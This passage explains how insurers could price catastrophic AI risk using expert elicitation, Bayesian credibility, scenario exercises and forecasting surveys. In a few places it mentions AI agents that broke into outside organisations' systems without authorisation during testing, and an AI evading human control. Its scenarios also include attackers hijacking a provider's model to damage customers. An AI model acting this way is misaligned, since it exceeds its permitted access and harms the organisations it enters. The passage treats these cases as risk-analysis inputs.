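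The price also included more than the losses insurers expected. In a conversation recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the insurance analyst Markus Gesmann says that after a disaster customers often think the risk is much higher than the insurer does, so the insurer can charge more. Some companies entered the terrorism market after 2001 for this reason. A high premium in such a market does not necessarily mean that the insurer's experts believe another attack is likely.

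### The Treasury's terrorism data call

Congress responded to the shortage of cover with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers have to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Each year, the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them, but not how likely it is.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this year's scenario, in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash, the types of building affected and a maximum of 168 hours for restoring the cloud service. Each insurer works out which of its policies would pay, how much would fall within its deductible and how much would pass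 to the government.

Insurers are well placed to answer this question because they know what they have insured and on what terms. All but the smallest firms have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The Treasury can add up their answers to find concentrations of risk that no single company can see. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

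Even a large number of responses may not provide independent estimates, because many insurers may use the same commercial software. Moody's, which now owns RMS, is developing a tool to help insurers complete the exercise. If the tool's damage estimates are wrong, hundreds of companies could repeat the error.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk, and they expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible disasters. The data call cannot do that by itself, because insurers have to assume that the Treasury's scenario has happened. Their answers can help set a policy limit or check whether an insurer could survive, but setting a premium also requires the scenario's probability, which the data call does not provide.

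### Cooke's classical model in political violence insurance

Insurers have also used scored experts. *Structured Expert Judgement in Adversarial Risk Assessment* (Werner and Ismail, 2021) used Cooke's classical model to estimate the frequency of terrorist attacks, strikes, riots and civil commotion, including insurgencies and civil wars, in several regions. Ismail worked for an underwriting business, and the estimates were intended for insurers that cover property and trade in unstable countries.

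Werner and Ismail stress that these risks involve intelligent opponents. Unlike a hurricane, an armed group may respond to new defenses by choosing a different target. Past attacks can therefore be a poor guide to future ones, and Werner and Ismail argue that expert judgment should at least supplement the records. The same reasoning applies to people who misuse AI systems, though less clearly to accidental failures.

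Political violence offers better seed questions than most rare disasters. Riots and small attacks happen every year, so an analyst can ask for last year's count in one country before asking for next year's count in another. The two questions have the same form, and the analyst can soon check the forecasts. However, an expert who predicts routine protests well may have no special ability to predict a civil war, which is much rarer.

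An underwriter cannot set a premium from a count of riots and battles alone, even if the count is accurate. Most riots damage nothing that a particular insurer covers, so the underwriter also needs the share of events that cause insured losses, and the cost of each. The premium also depends on the chance that several policyholders claim together, because one battle in a port can trigger many policies at once.

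### Combining expert judgment with a short loss record

As losses accumulate, an insurer should rely less on its experts and more on its records. Actuaries do this with credibility theory, taking a weighted average of the insurer's own experience and an outside estimate. In the Bayesian version, the outside estimate is a probability distribution, and the insurer updates it with each year of data.

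Gesmann gives an example from the early days of commercial aviation, when someone wanted to insure against mid-air collisions but none had yet occurred. A simple Bayesian model put the chance of at least one at about 14% a year. The same figure comes from assuming that every annual probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely and then observing five years without a collision, which gives (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 1/7. Gesmann counts 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths between 1955 and 2015, or about 18% a year.

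The match is impressive but partly lucky. With one quiet year instead of five, the formula gives 33%, and with ten it gives 8%. An insurer that applied it to AI agents after two years of sales without a catastrophic failure would put the annual probability of one at 25%. That figure depends only on the starting assumption and the age of the product, and uses no information about AI.

Expert judgment can replace the assumption that every probability is equally likely. If the experts' view of the annual rate is worth *a* events in *b* years of data, and the insurer then observes *N* events in *n* years, the updated rate is

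(a + N) ÷ (b + n).

The combined estimate equals Z × N/n + (1 − Z) × a/b, where N/n is the insurer's own record and Z = n/(n + b) is the weight on it. The ratio a/b is the experts' best estimate, and b measures how firmly they hold it.

The hypothetical insurer described earlier would lose $20,000 on every policy if one shared cause struck. It charges a pure premium of $200 because its experts expect one such event per 100 years. The table shows how the premium changes after ten years, depending on how much data the experts' opinion is worth.

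| | Opinion worth 100 years of data | Opinion worth 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Pure premium at the start | $200 | $200 |
| After ten years with no event | $182 | $100 |
| After ten years with one event | $364 | $1,100 |

The two opinions produce the same premium at first but very different ones later. An insurer that records only its experts' best estimate has no basis for choosing between the columns. Elicited percentiles are more useful because an analyst can fit a and b to them.

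Dominik Lambrigger, Pavel Shevchenko and Mario Wüthrich extended this approach in 2007 to operational risk, which covers a bank's losses from failed systems, fraud and human error. They combine industry-wide losses, the bank's own losses and experts' estimates. The industry data supply the starting distribution. They treat each expert's estimate as an imperfect measurement of the true rate λ, with an error that the analyst has to specify.

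Suppose the industry data are worth two payment-system failures in four years, or 0.5 a year, and the bank has had none in three years. Without an expert, the updated rate is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29 failures a year. Now an engineer who knows the system estimates one failure a year, and the analyst assumes that such estimates typically miss by 50%. The probability density of the true rate is then proportional to

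λ⁻³ exp(−7λ − 4/λ).

The 7 combines four years of industry data and three of the bank's own, and the 4 comes from the engineer's estimate and its assumed error. The distribution's mean is 0.66, more than twice the rate without the engineer's estimate. If the analyst assumes the estimate has a typical error of 100%, the mean falls to 0.49.

The assumed error is therefore as important as the engineer's answer. An analyst can estimate it from the spread of several experts' answers, or choose it by judgment. Seed questions could provide better evidence, because they show how far off experts' past estimates were. The basic method treats the experts' errors as independent, so it does not correct for a mistake they share.

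### What supervisors require

European rules accept expert judgment as an input to insurers' capital calculations. Under a 2015 regulation that implements Solvency II, assumptions must rest on the expertise of people with relevant knowledge and experience, and insurers must explain the assumptions' reliability and limitations to those who use them. European supervisory guidelines for insurers with their own capital models also call for documentation, approval at a suitably senior level and independent validation, with more scrutiny for assumptions that have a larger effect. Insurers should watch for evidence that an assumption has become false.

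State laws in the United States generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38 requires an actuary who uses a catastrophe model to understand its basics and assess whether it suits the purpose. The actuary may rely on outside experts for the science, but must consider whether they are qualified and whether others in their field have reviewed the model.

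Florida's review of hurricane models is stricter. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology is an independent panel of experts created by state law, according to its *Report of Activities* (2006). Its reviewers examine the models in person, and its *Professional Team Report* (2023) records a four-day visit to RMS. Approved models can still produce different loss estimates, as do the seven that Heitfield (2025) compares in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*.

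None of these rules requires insurers to test experts on seed questions or use a particular pooling method. An insurer could satisfy the European requirements with a well-documented panel of experts whose accuracy had never been tested. Many American rules also do not apply to the prices of reinsurance or surplus lines insurance, which covers unusual risks that ordinary insurers decline. Some specialist AI insurance is sold as surplus lines, so a regulator may never review the probability used to set the premium.

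Bank supervisors once let large banks calculate capital for operational risk using internal models that combined loss data with expert scenarios. Lambrigger and his colleagues designed their method for this purpose. In 2017, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed to replace these models with a standard formula. It had found them too complex, and banks' methods varied so much that supervisors could not compare the results.

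## Putting AI losses into questions experts can answer

Before asking experts for a probability, an underwriter has to specify exactly which loss the policy would pay for. If the question is only about "AI catastrophe", one expert may picture a week-long outage and another a pandemic, and their probabilities would differ even if they agreed about everything AI might do. Terrorism modellers could ask their experts about a more specific event, such as a truck bomb outside a particular tower.

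### Defining the loss in policy terms

A hypothetical insurer has 100,000 business customers who all use AI agents from one provider. It worries that an attacker could take control of the provider's model and use the agents to damage customers' systems. The policy wording determines most of the questions the insurer needs to ask experts. The peril is the cause of loss that the policy covers, here a deliberate attack through the provider and not an accidental fault. The period is one calendar year, and the wording must specify whether the attack or the claim must fall within it. The trigger is what must happen before the insurer pays, such as a customer losing the use of its systems for at least eight hours. If the policy limit is $250,000, the experts do not need to estimate how far a customer's loss might exceed that amount.

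The insurer can now ask a question with a definite answer: "What is the probability that, during 2027, an attacker who controls the provider's model makes the systems of at least 10,000 of our customers unusable for eight hours or more?"

Experts notice when such details are missing. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on whether criminals could create malware with an AI model's help. The participants wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a given task every time or only once. Some had already answered using different assumptions. Seven experts completed the workshop, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

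### Splitting the loss into links

Few people know enough about hackers, cloud systems and insurance contracts to answer the insurer's question in one step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of AI misuse into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An insurer also needs the share of the damage that its policies cover. The table applies this approach to the hypothetical insurer, using invented estimates.

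| Link | Who might know | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts each year to take over the provider's model | Analysts who track criminal groups | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Security engineers | 0.5% |
| Chance that the attacker reaches customers widely before anyone stops it | Engineers who run large cloud services | 10% |
| Share of the 100,000 customers who suffer a covered loss | Specialists who respond to cyberattacks | 20% |
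| Average loss for each of them | Claims adjusters | $150,000 |
| Share of that loss the policy pays | The insurer's own contract staff | 40% |

The first three estimates give 20 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.01 events a year, or about one per century. The last three give 20,000 customers × $60,000 = $1.2 billion per event. Multiplying frequency by severity gives $12 million a year, or $120 a policy.

That figure is too low for a pure premium if the experts are unsure of their answers. Suppose the first five estimates are medians, each with a 90% range from one-third of the median to three times the median. If each uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean of each estimate is about 1.25 times its median, because the high values pull it up. If the five errors are also independent, the mean of the product is about three times (1.25⁵) the product of the medians.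 The pure premium is therefore about $366. Analysts usually do this calculation by computer simulation, as they did for Montserrat.

The errors may not be independent. If attackers are more skilled than the experts believe, they may make more attempts, succeed more often and spread further. Extreme outcomes then become more likely, and the mean rises again. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

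Splitting the question can also make it harder for experts to steer the answer. In an interview with Vorbach in *Structured Expert Judgment*, the statistician Anca Hanea recommends that when experts might have a motive to slant their answers, they be asked for inputs to a model, because they cannot easily work out what the model will produce. This is useful for AI insurance, where the best-informed people may work for a developer that wants cheap cover or an underwriter that wants a high price. This approach would not work well with the six links above, since anyone can multiply them, but it might if each expert saw only one or two.

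Adding links to the chain does not always improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges whether a hostile government could break into a network draws on knowledge of many methods. If the analyst asks about only three specific methods, the estimate leaves out all the others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer different parts, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when an expert can estimate a step directly, or when data exist for the step as a whole but not for its parts. An insurer could check its chain by also asking a few experienced cyber underwriters to estimate the annual loss directly. A large difference between the two estimates would show that either the chain or the underwriters had left something out.

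### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, produced all three papers. Its researchers object that AI developers mostly measure what their models can do and then set rules for models that pass certain thresholds. Touzet and colleagues regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, which should output a likelihood and an amount of harm, which an underwriter would recognise as frequency and severity.

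Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the approach in nine models of cyberattacks. Types of attacker, target and method can combine in hundreds of ways, so they worked with four cybersecurity experts to choose nine representative scenarios, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure. For each scenario, they used case studies and threat reports to estimate the annual economic damage if attackers made little or no use of AI, then estimated how AI would change each link.

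Starting from a baseline without AI keeps part of the estimate close to real data. Insurers have seen many ransomware attacks, even if few of them involved AI. The baseline doesn't help estimate losses that only AI could cause, such as those from a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

Murray and colleagues checked whether their expert reviewers were paying attention by secretly changing three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for each. He objected to all three. The researchers take this as a sign that the process works, at least for cyber risk. It shows that this reviewer read the figures carefully and could spot a bad one, but he could still share the researchers' mistakes about the other nine.

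Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the scenarios, once before a discussion and once after it. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while a number of attacks has no upper limit. The disagreement still affects the price, because the pure premium is proportional to these quantities. Disagreement also grew as the experts considered more capable AI.

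Human panels are slow, so the researchers tried using AI models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones. When estimating quantities, they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI, and they were less uncertain, especially about the most capable systems. An insurer that relied on them would charge less and hold less capital than one that asked people. Nobody yet knows which group is more accurate. Simulated experts based on the same AI model are likely to share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

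By the models' estimates, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase came from different links, since AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and an underwriter should take that advice. The list of links is more useful because a second panel could estimate the same links and see where it disagreed with the first.

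### From a benchmark score to a probability

The workshop on malware shows in more detail how experts turn a test result into a probability. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles for testing AI models. Each puzzle comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, as a measure of difficulty. The experts considered one step in an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group that already has access tries to develop and install malware.

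Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The organisers then described five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest their AI model could solve. The experts worked in two groups, gave a first estimate, discussed it and then gave a final one. The table shows the final estimates of the five experts whose answers the researchers kept.

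| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups drew different conclusions from the same information. Group A thought many criminal groups lacked technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought real malware development was much messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals knew how to use AI well. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement. A better test would be an uplift study, which gives some people an AI model, withholds it from others, and measures how much more the people with the model achieve on a realistic task.

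An insurer that had hired only one of these groups would have seen little disagreement. On the hardest puzzle, the experts within each group were no more than five percentage points apart, while the gap between the groups was at least 32 points. Discussion may have contributed to this pattern. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Several small groups working separately would show the uncertainty better than one large group that talks until its answers converge.

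The choice of group would change the estimated losses from this kind of attack by a factor of about 1.9. An extra charge for the effect of AI would change by much more, because Group A estimated that the hardest-puzzle model would raise the chance of success by about 47 percentage points, while Group B estimated 13.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small and had only 15 minutes for each puzzle. Because the puzzles became steadily harder, some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. The organisers also did not test the experts on seed questions, so they had no evidence for preferring one group to the other. They report a 30–35% chance of success for the models available at the time of the workshop. That figure is already out of date because criminals can now use much more capable models.

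### Seed questions for AI risk

Hanea told Vorbach that good seed questions are hard to find in any field, and that no theorem proves they predict performance on the target questions. AI adds a difficulty, because a question that was relevant last year may concern a system nobody uses any more.

| Possible seed question | Link it could test | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next major model score on a hacking benchmark? | Whether attempts succeed | Within months, or once models approach the maximum score |
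| How many AI incidents will a public database record next quarter? | Number of attempts | Within months |
| What share of our ransomware claims last year exceeded $1 million? | Average loss per customer | Probably over several years |
| How many outside organisations will investigators find that an AI agent entered? | Success and spread | With each new model or set of safeguards |

Benchmark questions are easy to write and the answers arrive quickly. Experts who follow AI progress closely would do well on them, and that knowledge is relevant to the probability that an attack succeeds. But the two groups in the malware workshop disagreed about what a score means for real attacks, and they might have predicted the score itself equally well. When choosing benchmarks for its models, SaferAI looked for ones on which the best systems still scored well below the maximum. The same rule makes sense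 for seed questions, since everyone can guess the next score on a benchmark where models are already close to the maximum.

Incident counts seem closer to what an insurer wants to know, but a count could rise because of more accidents, more journalists looking for them or a broader definition. An expert could therefore score well on a question about the count by understanding how the database works. Murray and colleagues found AI incident reports too scarce for statistical use and warned that existing reports may reveal little about how new models behave.

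An insurer's own cyber claims are probably the best source of calibration questions for the later links in the chain. The answers are confidential, so experts cannot look them up. The questions can also have the same form as the target questions. For example, an expert could estimate how many customers claimed after a past cloud outage, and then how many would claim after an attack through an AI provider. The cost of a day without computers also changes more slowly than AI does. But experts who are good at estimating the cost of an outage may know little about how often an attacker could cause one, so the insurer should score and weight experts separately for each part of the chain.

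### Agent intrusions as precursor events

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. An insurer could treat these intrusions as precursors, meaning events that complete some of the steps towards a full loss but stop before it occurs. One such intrusion shows that an agent can break into a company's system, but not that the intrusion could spread to thousands of companies.

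Precursors are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose insurers expect five such intrusions a year, and experts think one in 200 would spread widely enough to cause a catastrophic loss. The estimated frequency is 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 a year, or one catastrophe every 40 years. Records can improve the estimate of intrusions per year fairly quickly, but they provide very little evidence about the chance that one spreads. If five intrusions have occurred and none has spread, the data rule out only spread probabilities above about 45% at the usual 5% significance level, so the experts' estimate of 0.5% would still be almost entirely a matter of judgment.

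Even the first number is hard to count. If hundreds of copies of one agent join the same attack, an analyst should normally count one event, because the copies share a model and a situation. The analyst also needs to know how many tests ended without an intrusion, and developers hold most of that information. During a test, developers may give an agent hacking tools and remove its usual safeguards, which would make an intrusion more likely than in ordinary business use. But they also watch their tests closely and may stop an intrusion that a small customer would miss.

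These cases could also supply a few seed questions. Before investigators publish their findings, an analyst might ask the panel how many organisations an agent had entered. Each case would provide only one or two questions, and these would depend on the same facts.

### How much a quiet record can show

None of these seed questions tests whether an expert can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Scoring rules cannot fix this, because there are too few outcomes to score. Suppose an expert gives an annual probability of 1 in 100 for a catastrophic attack through an AI provider, and a sceptic thinks the true figure is far lower. If the expert is right, the probability of *n* years without an attack is 0.99ⁿ. For a quiet record to count against the expert at the 5% level, this has to fall below 0.05:

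n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The insurer would need 299 independent years without an event. To reject a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000.

A motor insurer can collect 100,000 nearly independent trials in a year, because each policy is a separate test of whether someone crashes. If all of an AI insurer's customers depend on one provider, its 100,000 policies amount to one trial a year. Observing three providers would shorten the wait for enough data to about 100 years if their failures were independent, but the providers may use similar methods and face the same attackers. The models would also change many times in that period.

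Simulation can produce 299 trials in an afternoon, but they test only the kinds of attack that the designers thought to include. A thousand simulations without a loss are therefore much weaker evidence that the risk is low than a thousand actual years without one.

### How the choice of curve determines the tail

A similar problem affects the size of the loss. Suppose an expert says that an AI failure, if it happened, would have a median cost of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $100 million. The insurer wants to know about losses beyond that, so an analyst has to extend the estimate with a curve, commonly a lognormal or a Pareto. With these percentiles, the Pareto curve gives a probability of $5 million ÷ *x* that the loss exceeds *x*, for any *x* above $5 million. Each tenfold increase in *x* therefore divides the probability by ten. Under the lognormal curve, each further tenfold increase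 divides it by a larger number than the last.

| | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| 95th percentile | $100 million | $100 million |
| 99th percentile | $260 million | $500 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $0.76 billion | $5 billion |
| Average payment per event, with a $100 million limit | $20.9 million | $20.0 million |
| Average payment per event, with a $1 billion limit | $26.4 million | $31.5 million |
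| Average payment per event, with no limit | $26.6 million | Infinite |

Both curves match the expert's two answers exactly, but they differ by a factor of more than six at the 99.9th percentile. Knowing the expert's 5th percentile would not determine the tail, because an analyst can use one curve for ordinary losses and another for the tail. Asking for the 99.9th percentile directly would replace the analyst's assumption with an expert's guess that nobody could check.

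This Pareto curve gives an infinite average, even though no real loss can exceed the value of everything there is to lose. If the analyst cuts off the curve, the average depends on the cutoff, rising by $11.5 million with each tenfold increase.

With a limit of $100 million, the two curves give almost the same expected payment, so the insurer can largely ignore the disagreement about the tail. But the limit has to apply to the whole event. If 1,000 customers each have a separate $100 million limit and one failure hits them all, the insurer could still owe $100 billion.

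### Scenarios for events nobody has imagined

A chain of questions covers only events someone has thought of. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wants a regular institution to search for new ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those "God alone knows". In the paper's method, one group writes a detailed story about a possible AI disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost. In the Treasury's terrorism exercise, by contrast, insurers estimate only the cost. The organisers add the underwriters' result to a running total, publish it and start again with a new story.

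In the model, each type of catastrophe *k* occurs at random at an average rate λₖ and costs ξₖ on average, so the expected annual loss is the sum of λₖξₖ. Carpenter and colleagues compare this total with the estimate of an analyst who does not take part in the exercise. This analyst would notice only a fraction π of each imagined risk, and so would underestimate the expected annual loss from each by (1 − π)λₖξₖ.

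For example, suppose the writers produce three scenarios. The underwriters expect the first once in 200 years at a cost of $2 billion, the second once in 500 years at $10 billion, and the third once in 1,000 years at $20 billion. Together they add $10 million + $20 million + $20 million = $50 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who noticed only 30% of this risk would leave out $35 million.

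This calculation measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' cost estimates rather than the true cost. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in those estimates but assume that the errors average out to zero. If underwriters systematically overestimate rare disasters, each new scenario could make the total less accurate. In the example, if the third scenario really happens once in 100,000 years, including it adds $20 million to an estimate that should have risen by only $0.2 million.

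Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call hyperanxiety, and it is one reason they want to keep the writers separate from the underwriters. Writers try to invent a convincing disaster and may come to believe in it. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story find it easier to call it nearly impossible. The separation is sensible and resembles the practice of keeping people who write seed questions off the panel. But Carpenter and colleagues also assume in their model that the underwriters' judgment improves as the imagined disaster gets larger, and they offer no evidence for this.

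Detailed stories also make probabilities harder to estimate, and separation does not solve this. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars on a winter morning. The detail helps an underwriter estimate the cost, but it also makes that exact event extremely unlikely, since the attacker could choose another city, month or building. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a general one that includes it, although it cannot be. An insurer needs the probability of the family of similar attacks, so someone has to decide which attacks it includes. If two stories represent the same family, adding the probabilities estimated from them counts some attacks twice.

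Carpenter and colleagues list further weaknesses. Their basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but one successful attack may inspire others, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. Writers may keep returning to dramatic or familiar stories. Published scenarios could give criminals ideas, and an AI system trying to evade human control might favour methods nobody had written about. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce these risks but prevent outsiders from checking those scenarios.

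The process cannot estimate how much risk remains unimagined. A hundred scenarios may cover most of the danger or very little of it, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that participants may become overconfident that they have covered everything. An insurer can protect itself by listing the perils it covers and excluding the rest, but its customers then bear any loss from a peril nobody thought to list.

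## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe

Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The researchers mostly wanted to inform governments and the public, so few of their questions describe a loss that an insurance policy would cover. But the answers show how far informed people disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, runs a continuing study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the latest results on catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026.

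For each of two scenarios, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the date closest to an insurance policy sold today, the difference is more than twelvefold.

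To get a single probability, an insurer would have to estimate how likely each future is. In an earlier survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts put the chance of rapid progress at 23%. If an insurer used that figure and treated every other future as slow, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 0.23 × 1% + 0.77 × 0.08%, or about 0.29%. About four-fifths of this comes from the rapid future, so the result depends heavily on the 23% estimate.

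The institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, so the 23% figure is a forecast of the panel's answers and not a probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out the difference.

### Disagreement between individuals and between groups

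Medians also don't show how much the members of a panel disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. An insurer that relied on one expert would therefore see only part of the uncertainty, even if that expert described her doubts honestly.

A survey about disease outbreaks shows individual answers more clearly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The researchers asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less,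 and a quarter gave 1% or more.

Suppose a policy paid its full $100 million limit whenever such an outbreak occurred. The pure premium would be $5,000 at the forecasters' lower quartile, $300,000 at the median and $1 million at the upper quartile. The upper-quartile premium is 200 times the lower-quartile one, and half of the forecasters gave answers at or beyond those quartiles.

The best-known comparison between groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. It used the same 10% threshold as the 2026 survey. The median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For 2030, the medians were 0.35% and 0.01%, a much larger relative gap.

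The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the "concerned" group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%.

| Event | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 0.005% (lower quartile) | 1% (upper quartile) | 200 |
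| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% (median superforecaster) | 0.35% (median expert) | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% (median superforecaster) | 12% (median expert) | 6 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 3% (median expert) | 8 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% (median sceptic) | 20% (median concerned expert) | 170 |

The last ratio overstates the disagreement among experts in general because the organisers chose people with opposing views. The ratios between tournament medians understate it because each group included people whose estimates were well above or below the group's median.

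Experts and superforecasters are much closer on smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the institute also asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to about 16%. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

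The wording also affected the median. Some respondents were asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. Most respondents answered a question with no deadline, so their answers cannot be converted into an annual rate.

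### From a probability by 2100 to a policy year

If the rate of catastrophe is constant, a probability *P* over *n* years implies an annual probability of

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

If an expert gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe in the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, the annual probability is 1 − 0.95^(1/74), or about 0.07%. The pure premium for a policy that pays $100 million after such an event is then about $69,000 a year.

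But the expert may not think the rate is constant. If she believes all the danger falls between 2040 and 2060, because only a far more capable AI could cause such a disaster, her annual probability is about 0.26% during those 20 years and zero for a policy sold today. Experts also disagree about when such AI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If it does arrive before 2100, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

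The 2026 catastrophe forecasts have three deadlines, so an analyst can calculate a separate rate for each period. In the rapid future, the forecast chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 99% through 2030 and 95% through 2050. If none has happened by the end of 2030, the chance of one in the next 20 years is therefore 4 in 99, or about 0.21% a year.

| Period | Slow progress, annual probability | Rapid progress, annual probability |
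|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.018% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.046% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.020% | 0.11% |
| Constant rate to 2100 | 0.027% | 0.14% |

An insurer that started from the 2100 figure and assumed a constant rate would undercharge by about a third for the next few years if progress is rapid, and overcharge by about half if it is slow. These rates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions and may not match any one expert's views.

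Forecasts of pandemics follow a similar pattern. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into annual rates. The experts' annual probability of a pandemic from a genetically engineered pathogen nearly doubled between 2023–2030 and 2030–2050, rising by 0.17 percentage points. Both experts and superforecasters expected this probability to fall after 2050.

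An insurer can reprice a one-year policy at renewal, so it does not need to know the rate in 2060. A forecast to 2030 is more useful to it than one to 2100, even though the tournament's two groups disagreed by a larger factor about 2030.

### Catastrophes that do not match a policy

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of near-term harm. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24 types of AI risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

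Saeri and colleagues reported an average probability of catastrophic harm of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies take no further precautions. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These figures are far higher than the tournament's 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, partly because Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million.

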